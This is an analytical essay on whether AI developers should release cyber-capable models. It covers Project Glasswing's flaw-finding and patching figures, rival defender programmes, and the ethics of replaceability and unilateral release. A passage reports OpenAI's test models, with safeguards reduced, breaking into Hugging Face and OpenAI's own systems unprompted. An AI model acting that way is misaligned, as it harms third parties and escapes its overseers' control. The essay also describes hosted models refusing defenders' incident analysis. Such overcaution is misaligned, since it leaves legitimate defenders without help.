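The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and were expected to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and said it would report publicly within 90 days. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations,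 which support the volunteers who would have to fix many of the flaws. The free use for finding flaws was worth up to 25 times as much, at Anthropic's own prices, as this cash support for the organisations helping to fix them.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications, which had been poorly represented in the first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model, which is a sensible precaution against theft, but it takes time.

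### What the defenders found

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Opus 4.6.

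The Firefox result is the best evidence for the defender-first approach, because Mozilla could search its own code, write the fixes and send them out in its next release, and users only had to install the update. For most of the 10,000 flaws, the public has only the total, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them before users install the patches would help attackers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

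### From finding to fixing

Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects is easier to follow, because the company publishes a count for each stage. Openwall (2026), a security site, carried a copy of the figures from 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
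| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patches known to be installed by users | no figure | no figure |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled.

Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about a flaw, because somebody has to reproduce it, judge its severity, check for an existing fix and write a report. Anthropic hired six security firms to do this. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 94% of them as real, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and many others went unreported because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity. Maintainers received another 3,225 reports without an outside check, in some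 cases at their own request.

The maintainers then have to write, test and release a patch, often as volunteers. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Anthropic concluded in May that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress in software security.

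Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the patch count to improve. It was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, and the count was probably too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The 90 days have since passed for flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them. Some of the reports may have been duplicates, which would raise that share, but the real share is probably lower because many of the patches must be for later reports.

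Patching doesn't seem to have sped up either. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 patches by around the end of August. That works out to roughly 24 patches a week over the summer and 21 a week in the autumn. At that rate, clearing November's backlog would take about four years, even if nobody reported another flaw.

Not all of the backlog is urgent. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real, because its public ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This second criticism is weaker, because a withdrawn finding need not be a false alarm. Anthropic's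 *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding can count as withdrawn because somebody edited its details or because it duplicated a known flaw.

Companies that fix their own code have done much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy and a weaker one than the Glasswing partners had, but the companies didn't have to find a volunteer, persuade them that the flaw was real and wait for a fix. This fits the head-start calculation, in which faster deployment helps defenders more than a longer head start does.

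SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached the same view of the bottleneck in June. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program, built with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers help write the patches and review findings before maintainers see them.

The table lacks the figure that matters most to the race argument, the number of patch installations. Anthropic warns that a patch made "upstream", meaning in the original project, may not be widely installed. So nobody can say how many computers were safer when GLM-5.3 arrived than they would have been without Project Glasswing.

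### How much of this was the model

The race argument holds only if defenders needed this particular capability. In June, Epoch AI collected the public evidence and separated the skill of finding flaws from the skill of exploiting them, which Anthropic had announced together.

The evidence for a leap in exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

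The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, including up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic. A company that searched its code as hard with an older model might also have found many flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a publicised flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

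Epoch AI's best example of a modest result was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked programs. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier scanners.

Mythos Preview did make the sorting easier. Epoch AI found that it produced fewer false alarms and judged severity better than earlier models, partly because writing a working exploit is a good way to check that a flaw is real. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, also praised its speed and its help in reducing false alarms.

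If Epoch AI is right, Mythos Preview was furthest ahead in the skill attackers most needed, while defenders could have done a good part of their searching with models already on the market. That strengthens the case for withholding the model from the public. It also weakens the claim that defenders needed this model, and suggests that some of Project Glasswing's success came from the money and attention it brought to old code.

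### How the window closed

The first partners had about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The organisations admitted in June had 12 at most. Landolt and colleagues assumed that users take nine weeks to install a patch. If developing the patch takes another two weeks, a June partner had about one week to find and report a flaw. A water company that joined in June was therefore unlikely to get much of a head start by searching for flaws itself, though it could still benefit from fixes that Microsoft or the Linux maintainers had begun in April.

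These dates assume that attackers waited for an open-weight model, though sophisticated ones may have found a substitute sooner.

OpenAI ran its own defender programmes. In April it announced that it was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber and had given the model to the British and American government institutes for testing. In June it released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders. OpenAI reported that this model scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 81.8% for the public GPT-5.5. The gap is small, but scores on CyberGym are close to the ceiling and may understate the difference. For many vetted defenders, the main benefit was probably that the model refused fewer requests. In August, when OpenAI launched another permissive version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, Axios reported that defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading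 models. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presented a successor trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the American government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Such an order can cut off a defender who depends on a hosted model overnight, while anyone who has downloaded open weights keeps them. By early October, however, Anthropic was offering the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

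Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public, but *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". The public therefore got a very capable model with much of the disputed capability blocked, which is quite different from the open release that Saxe and Zuckerberg favour.

Security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions through the Cyber Verification Program. From 6 October, the program had three tiers, which *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) calls Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. A red team attacks its own organisation, or a client, with permission. Existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), applicants accept closer monitoring in exchange for models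 without the usual filters.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) launched a longer-term programme called the Cyber Mission and said of Project Glasswing, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The new programme provides on-site engineers as well as models to power, water and transport operators, and free regular scans to open-source projects. The engineers can help with installation, which another model can't do alone, but more scans will lengthen the queue unless somebody also writes the patches.

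By then the developers no longer agreed on whether the window was open. Anthropic had already reported that models like Mythos Preview had arrived elsewhere, but on 21 October OpenAI still said the window was open. Both can be right if OpenAI meant capabilities stronger than GLM-5.3's. But by that standard the window never closes, because a better model is always still to come. A developer who says that defenders have a window should name the capability that will close it, so that people can later check the forecast.

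### Who was left out

In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

Starting with companies such as Microsoft and Apple made sense, because a fix in their software can protect millions of customers who never used the model. Those companies were also best able to act on what the model found. But a fix to Windows does little for a hospital that has its own old software.

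Inviting more organisations would not have solved this on its own, because hospitals, schools, water utilities and town governments often can't run such models themselves. OpenAI's plan therefore relies partly on managed security providers, outside firms that look after their clients' computers. TechInformed notes that this moves more of the risk to those providers. One provider may have remote access to hundreds of clients' systems, so a break-in at that provider could expose them all. OpenAI later aimed a programme at the people who protect water, electricity, banking and local government, and acknowledged that many had few staff, small budgets and ageing systems.

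### The Hugging Face break-in

Hosted models could also refuse to help a defender in an emergency. In July, they refused to analyse the records of the break-in for Hugging Face, whose staff turned to GLM-5.2 instead.

The records of an attack contain the attacker's commands, so a filter can block a request to explain them because it looks much like a request for help with an attack. Using an open-weight model avoided this problem, and running it locally also kept the records, which may have contained passwords or customers' data, inside the company.

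However, an open model some months behind the frontier was good enough for Hugging Face, which did not need one as strong as Mythos Preview. So the incident supports letting defenders keep the capable open models they already have, but it provides little evidence on whether a developer should publish the weights of its most dangerous model. Hugging Face is also an AI company with the skill and equipment to run a large model at short notice. A small hospital faced with the same refusals would probably have had nothing to switch to.

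OpenAI's own models carried out the intrusion, after OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full cyber abilities. Nobody told the models to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Brockman admitted that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world.

The incident complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate. It only weakly supports Williamson's warning about sophisticated attackers, because no outside attacker had obtained a model. But the harm came from a model in internal testing, so withholding a model from the public doesn't make it safe. A developer that compares release with withholding has to count accidents like this one among the risks of withholding.

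### Black October

Many serious flaws became public in October, and people began to call the month "Black October". The best-known was PHP2Shell, and another was in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code. In the middle of the month Microsoft patched a record 1,413 flaws in one release, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*.

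Judging the danger by the number of flaws exaggerates it. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* accepts that PHP2Shell and a flaw called Brotli were real threats, but argues that a serious flaw isn't urgent for every organisation. A company that doesn't use the affected software has nothing to fix, and raising the alarm about every flaw makes it harder to decide what to fix first.

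Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, looks closely at the wave in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* because it bore on his own earlier argument. A few weeks before, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. Attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that more than a month later there was little public sign of change. He expected this test to show that the people warning about open weights were wrong.

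On 30 October he largely stood by this but wrote that he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought some of the language had been too strong, including podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that the model in the hands of criminals "would be an actual disaster". Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on that question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

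Lambert is right that a flaw is only one part of an attack. In the Firefox test with GLM-5.3, for example, an attacker would still have had to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. But it is doubtful that what happened in September shows what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, the large software companies had been patching for months, and the warning was widely known. An open-weight Mythos released in April would have come before any of this work. The quiet after GLM-5.3's release might therefore have been due to defenders' head start.

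The head start may not fully explain the quiet either, because thousands of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched at the time. Perhaps the large companies fixed the flaws that mattered most, which Anthropic's open-source figures don't include. Or perhaps a shortage of flaws never held most attackers back, in which case both the fears about an early release and the benefits claimed for Project Glasswing were exaggerated.

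### Defenders succeeding or attackers catching up

If defenders were succeeding, we would expect a wave of newly disclosed flaws. They had better models and more money, so they found more flaws, and a flaw usually becomes public when somebody fixes it or when the deadline for fixing it passes. For flaws that researchers reported in July under a 90-day deadline, that date would have fallen in October. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency cyber teams were strained, and takes the strain as a sign that the system was working.

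The increase in published flaws and patches could also come from attackers catching up. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about two months, long enough for attackers to start finding flaws with it and exploiting them. A defender who discovers an attack in progress publishes the flaw and a patch, so the count rises whether defenders or attackers found the flaw first.

Evidence about who got to a flaw first is more useful than the count. Microsoft's release included a Windows flaw that attackers were already exploiting, so attackers got to that one first. If it was the only such flaw among the 1,413, Microsoft was ahead of known attacks on more than 99.9% of them when it issued the patches. That is encouraging, but the figure leaves out attacks that victims haven't noticed, and attackers could start using the patches to work out the flaws the same day. Both explanations are probably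 partly true, with defenders responsible for most of the disclosures and attackers for some of the most urgent ones.

The largest theft of the month is weak evidence about the effect of these models. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers hijacked an AI tool during the attack, but the security executive Ori Segal, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), pointed out that the tool belonged to Binance and argued that the other steps needed no AI. Lambert also noted that cryptocurrency firms suffered huge thefts long before these models existed.

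We can't know whether early access helped, because we can't compare 2026 with a 2026 in which nobody got it. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, so even companies outside Project Glasswing had a strong new model. Anthropic chose partners whose software was unusually important, so they differ from other companies, and their fixes also protected outsiders. If partners and outsiders suffered equally few attacks, the programme could have done nothing or helped both.

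The staggered admissions offer a partial substitute. The second group joined eight weeks after the first, so researchers could compare how quickly the number of flaws fell in each group during those weeks and how often attackers exploited them. They would have to match companies with similar software, and serious attacks may be too rare to show a difference in so short a period.

Anthropic's ledger could provide better evidence. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that conceals the details but lets anyone check them later. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. When attackers exploit a flaw in one of the scanned projects, researchers could eventually check whether Anthropic had already found it and how long it had gone unpatched since then. They would need their own dated copies of the ledger, because Anthropic adds entries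 in large batches and takes the listed dates from its own records. If many of the exploited flaws had gone unpatched for months after Anthropic found them, more early access to a flaw-finding model would help little until defenders could patch faster. If hardly any were in the ledger, the defenders were searching in the wrong places or not searching enough.

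## Whether being replaceable excuses the one who acts

Suppose a developer correctly predicts that criminals will have an equally good model within weeks, whatever the developer does. The race argument still needs a moral premise, because a prediction about what other people will do doesn't by itself make it permissible to do the same. An agent is replaceable if someone else would do the act should the agent refuse. In the 1970s, philosophers debated how much this excuses the agent, and their main example was a scientist offered work on weapons.

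### George and his rival

Bernard Williams described the case in his critique of utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist wants to help George partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

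Under utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effects on everyone's welfare, George should take the job, since his family gains and the research slows down. Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be the right answer, while a utilitarian has to find it obvious. He traced the disagreement to what he called negative responsibility. If George refuses the job knowing that this will lead to a worse outcome than accepting it, a utilitarian must hold him responsible for that outcome, even though another man does the research. In Williams's view, this leaves out the idea that a person is responsible for his own acts in a way that he isn't for anyone else's.

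Utilitarian reasoning also leaves out integrity. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments on which he has built his life. Utilitarianism asks him to drop it because another person's ambitions have changed which choice has the best outcome. It treats him as a means of turning everyone's wishes into the best overall result. A utilitarian might reply that George should refuse because the job would make him so miserable. Williams rejected this defence because, if taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, George's misery about it is irrational by the same standards and can't carry much weight.

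Williams allowed that replaceability can matter. In his other case, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though he didn't think utilitarian questions alone could show it. He asked how much it matters that the people at risk are there in front of Jim, rather than somewhere else or in the future.

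An engineer who has always opposed building hacking tools is in George's position, and Williams gives her a good reason to refuse a job that involves them. But the objection from integrity supports people who already want to refuse. It gives George's rival little reason to do so, because he has no commitment to betray. A company founded to build powerful models is in some ways closer to the rival than to George.

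### The weapons scientist and the bandits

Two years later, Jonathan Glover discussed the same kind of scientist in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975). Glover's scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa made the same argument. Glover observed that if the argument works, it is hard to think of a wicked act it wouldn't excuse, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or as a gas chamber supervisor at Belsen.

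Glover separated two claims that are often confused: that my act makes only a tiny difference, and that it makes no difference at all. He used a story about bandits to reject the first as an excuse. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody. But each bowl held a hundred beans, and the villagers are exactly as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each act counts as a fraction of it, so if a hundred acts like mine cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm.

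A developer who calls the marginal risk of a release negligible may be making the bandits' mistake. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a ruinous attack by one in ten thousand for each of 200,000 small organisations, such as schools and clinics. None of them would notice the change in its own risk, but we should expect attacks to ruin twenty more of them each year.

The bandit example doesn't refute the second claim, though. Each bandit's bean is missing from the bowl because of him, whereas the scientist argues that the same quantity of weapons will exist whether or not he works on them, so no part of it is due to him. Glover thought the best reply was to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for useful research to do instead, which the next candidate for the post might never have done. His refusal may slightly discredit weapons work among his colleagues, and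 he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and secretly plans to work slowly, he has to keep up a deception that may spread to the rest of his life.

These effects often defeat the excuse, but Glover admitted that they don't always. If the scientist has a large family, no influence and almost no hope of other work, taking the job may be better on balance, and Glover thought that in such a case we should accept the argument. He added that people should sometimes keep quiet about having accepted it.

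Glover's limits on this excuse apply more strongly to a leading AI company than to an obscure chemist. He remarked that a stand by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, while most people attract little notice. Anthropic attracted a lot of attention when it withheld Mythos Preview. A company like that also has other useful work for its staff, such as helping maintainers with their backlog of patches. And it announces its reasoning to competitors, who can then adopt the same reasoning.

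Glover was equally unsympathetic to people who only want clean hands. He took a principle from a speech by Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. Glover thought that someone who follows this principle at other people's expense cares too much about his own virtue. He retold the story in *The Brothers Karamazov* of a wicked old woman who once gave an onion to a beggar. Her guardian angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire, but when other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. If a developer refuses to share a tool that would have found the flaw in a bank's software, the developer's good conscience does not help the bank's customers.

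### Two fatal shots

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) discusses overdetermined harms, which have more than one sufficient cause. In one example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. On a simple test, an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. By this test, neither X nor Y harmed the man, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. Parfit found it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

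Parfit defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have spared the victim the harm if they had all acted differently. X and Y both belong to it. Fred Astaire could also have acted differently that day, but he is excluded because the victim would have escaped the harm if only X and Y had done so.

The definition excuses some people who kill. In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked a man into drinking poison, and the man will die in agony within minutes. Y can save a third person's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, instantly and without pain. Here the smallest group is X alone, because without the poison Y would not have acted. Parfit concluded that Y does what he ought to do. This is probably the best philosophical support a developer could find, since Y saves someone by causing a death that was coming anyway. But Y knows that the man has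 already drunk the poison, which is much more than a developer knows when forecasting that a rival will publish something next year.

In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough and unfinished draft, Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups, writing that "the mistake was mine". He distinguished what would be right if the agent knew all the facts from what is right given what the agent has reason to believe, and he tied blame to the second. If two strangers happen to shoot at the same moment, each has attempted murder, and we can blame both without working out what they did together. He added that they don't deserve half the blame each. If they had agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to fire. If they hadn't agreed but each was certain that the other would fire, blame may depend on their motives. He also thought that where holding back can't make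 things worse, a person should hold back if there is "the slightest chance" that enough others will too.

This version suits AI releases better because it deals with people who are unsure what others will do. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a rival will publish an equivalent model on the same day, to the same users. Its own release then adds, on average, a tenth of the harm it would do alone and a tenth of the good. The forecast shrinks both by the same proportion, so it can't turn a harmful release into a beneficial one. A tenth of the harm may still be a lot, and Parfit pointed out that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore even a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

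His advice to hold back is harder to apply, because withholding a model may leave defenders without it, which can make things worse.

### Which releases resemble the two shots

A release is overdetermined only if the same attackers could get an equivalent from someone else at the same time. OpenAI's publication of the full GPT-2 in November 2019 comes close, because two recent graduates had put their own version online in August. A company that published a near copy of GLM-5.3 a week after the original would be in a similar position. If a hostile state has already stolen a model, publishing it is overdetermined for that state, but not for petty criminals who had no other way to get it.

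Most early releases give attackers a capability sooner than they would otherwise have had it. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had them months before an open equivalent appeared. If criminals had then used the model to break into a clinic in June, we would not need a theory about groups to see that Anthropic had made the difference, because without the release the clinic would have been safe from that attack in June. It would be a poor defence to say that attackers would have got the capability eventually, since a murder victim would also have died eventually. Parfit wrote in the 1988 draft that killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life, so on this view a murderer does wrong by making a death happen sooner.

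The case would look different by December if a rival had published an equivalent model in November. Neither company alone could then have prevented a December attack that either model made possible, and the two would be in the position of X and Y.

The 1984 definition also handles one case badly. Suppose the rival is ready to publish but doesn't because the first company already has. This is like a shooting in which one man fired while another stood by with a loaded gun, ready to fire if the first did not. The bystander did nothing, so it is hard to count him as part of a group that together killed the victim. Yet hardly anyone would acquit the shooter just because someone else was ready to fire. A developer who makes the race argument before any rival has released anything is claiming to be in the shooter's position.

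### Counting only the difference

The consequentialist defence starts from the people at risk. If George's refusal means that the weapons arrive sooner, their victims gain nothing from his integrity. Smart used the term "rule worship" for keeping a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good, and asked why anyone who cared about human happiness would do that. *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill, 2014) argues that every moral theory, not only utilitarianism, should treat making a difference as one important consideration. That seems right, since even someone who thinks George may refuse would want to know how many deaths the refusal is likely to cause.

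"I will do less harm than my replacement" can therefore be a real reason, but only if taking the place keeps the replacement out. George's laboratory has one post, and if he fills it, the zealot has to go elsewhere. An arms order works in much the same way, because a government that has bought its rifles from one country doesn't need to buy them again from another. Releasing a model, however, doesn't stop other developers from releasing theirs. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards although Anthropic's better-protected models were already on the market. A safer product may take customers or money away from a more dangerous one, or lead rivals to copy its precautions, but a developer that wants to use George's defence would need evidence that its product did so.

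The defence fits a single employee better, but even there the comparison is complicated. Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference* (2012) criticises comparing oneself with one replacement, since in reality there is a chain of them. If a cautious engineer turns down a job at a leading laboratory, the laboratory may hire someone from a competitor, which then has to hire someone too. The eventual effect could be a vacancy in a different part of the industry. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours had promoted the replaceability argument, but its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warned that much more detailed analysis is needed before concluding from the argument that a job has little impact. It also noted that someone who fits a position well is probably not especially replaceable. The excuse is therefore weakest for the researchers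 whom laboratories most want to hire.

Anyone who judges acts only by the difference they make has to apply that rule to good acts as well. In Parfit's example, I can save either J's life or K's arm, and someone else will certainly save J if I don't. I should save K's arm, because my rescuing J would benefit nobody. By the same reasoning, a developer who is sure that rivals will soon give defenders an equally good tool for finding software flaws should spend its effort on something the rivals won't do, such as paying people to write and install patches.

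### Supplying the means

Many people would answer the consequentialist by distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. A developer who releases a dangerous model does something, while one who withholds it at most allows others to go ahead. But Williams thought this distinction, though important, was too unclear to rely on much in hard cases, and Glover was more sceptical still. The distinction also gives the developer a defence, because criminals choose to break into the clinic and the company doesn't. Williams insisted that Jim's refusal would not make the soldiers shoot, and a developer could likewise insist that its release makes nobody attack.

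Complicity is a better objection, because it accounts for somebody else committing the crime. Suppose a gang of robbers has two willing drivers. The one who drives can't excuse himself by saying the other would have done it, because he knowingly helped. A developer is usually less involved, since most of its users are honest and it doesn't know which ones aren't. It is more like a shop that sells lock picks to anyone who walks in. Vetting customers therefore reduces the developer's complicity, even if the customers it turns away eventually find another supplier.

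What the developer knew also matters. Jonathan Bennett's *Positive and Negative Relevance* observes that ignorance may excuse a person who opened a gate, and may equally excuse one who could have closed it and didn't. But a developer that has published a warning can't easily plead ignorance. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone after warning in May that nobody had adequate safeguards, it could not have called the resulting attacks a surprise.

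The other common objection is that the excuse is too easy to use, since any company with rivals can offer some version of it. An arms exporter with a foreign competitor, for example, can claim that refusing an order would only move the factory jobs abroad. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog discusses the same argument in finance, where some people take lucrative jobs to give the money away. It notes that they can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while the harm feels less personal because they share responsibility for it.

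Any competitive trade can argue that someone else will act if it doesn't, so we can't use the argument to decide which trades are acceptable. Glover checked the alternatives and side effects case by case instead of rejecting the argument for this reason. That seems the right response, but it means that "someone else will" is never enough alone. A flaw-finding model differs from a shipment of rifles to an oppressive police force because a clinic can use the model to protect itself, while a policeman's rifle doesn't protect a demonstrator. But that benefit would be just as good a reason for release if the developer had no competitors.

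### Justification and excuse

Justifying an act means showing that it was right, all things considered, while excusing it means accepting that it was wrong but showing that the agent deserves less blame, perhaps because she was ignorant or acted under a threat. People who argue that others would have done the same thing anyway seldom make clear whether they are justifying the act or excusing it.

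Replaceability can be part of a justification, as one term in a calculation of benefits and harms, but it is a weak excuse. Ignorance and threats lessen blame because they limit what the agent knows or can choose, and a rival's willingness to do the same thing limits neither. Commercial pressure is closer to an excuse, because a company that would go bankrupt if it waited faces something like a threat, although Williams remarked that most people who say "you leave me with no alternative" are lying. Glover warned against judging acts by our opinion of the people who do them. We may admire someone for refusing and still think the refusal was a mistake. Similarly, releasing a model may be the right thing to do even if the company's only motive is to gain market share.

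A developer who says an early release is justified has to show the calculation, including when others would have had the capability and which attackers would have had it. The developer also has to choose the least harmful way of getting the benefit. If monitored access would give clinics what they need, a rival's publishing its weights next year doesn't justify the developer publishing its own now.

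A developer that was right to release a model may still owe something to the people the release harms. A driver who swerves into a garden wall to avoid a child has done the right thing, but should still pay for the wall. Similarly, if a release protects a thousand organisations and exposes ten to attack, those ten bear the harm of a decision that protected the others. The developer could pay for their recovery, or insure against such claims before it releases the model.

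Proving a claim would be difficult. The records of a hosted service may show that an attacker used the model, but nobody may ever find out which published weights a criminal ran at home. A compensation fund that all developers paid into would avoid this problem. Where two releases each made an attack possible, each developer could point to the other and the victim would get nothing. One remedy is to let the victim claim the full amount from either and leave the two companies to divide the bill, as many legal systems do when several people cause the same damage. (Whether the law of a particular country already obliges a developer to pay is a separate matter.)

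A developer that offers an excuse owes more, because it has admitted a wrong. It owes repair to the victims whether or not the release helped anyone else, and it has to change whatever led to the mistake. Excuses of this kind also get weaker with repetition. Brockman's admission that OpenAI had underestimated its models may reduce the company's blame for the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI can't offer the same excuse if it happens again.

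## Whether one developer may decide for everyone

Even if a developer compensates the clinics its release exposed to attack, the clinics had no say in the decision. The last premise of the race argument is that a developer may make such a decision on its own judgement. That is plainly doubtful if the developer is greedy or careless, but the premise has a problem even if the developer is neither. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when any one of several parties can take a step alone, somebody will take it too often, even if all of them want only what is best for everyone. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

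### Five careful developers

Suppose five developers have the same dangerous model, and each asks whether releasing it would do more good than harm. The true value of a release is −1, so nobody should release it. The developers don't know this value, so each estimates it with a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the true value. Each developer releases the model if its own estimate is above zero.

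A developer makes the wrong choice only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The model stays unreleased only if all five developers get it right, and the chance of that is

0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.42

Each developer is right 84% of the time, but somebody still releases the model 58% of the time. With ten developers, the chance of a release rises to 82%.

Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A release likewise depends on the highest estimate of its value rather than the average, and the highest estimate tends to rise as more parties make estimates.

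Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite failure. Suppose a release has a true value of +1 and each of the five developers approves it 84% of the time. All five approve only 42% of the time, so a release that would have done good is usually blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

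These figures depend on assumptions that only partly fit AI companies. They assume that developers' errors are independent, but AI companies read the same test results and hire each other's staff, so they probably share some mistakes. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release would fall to 16%, the same as for a single developer. Commercial pressure increases the chance. If it raised every estimate by half a point, each developer would be wrong 31% of the time, and at least one would release the harmful model 84% of the time.

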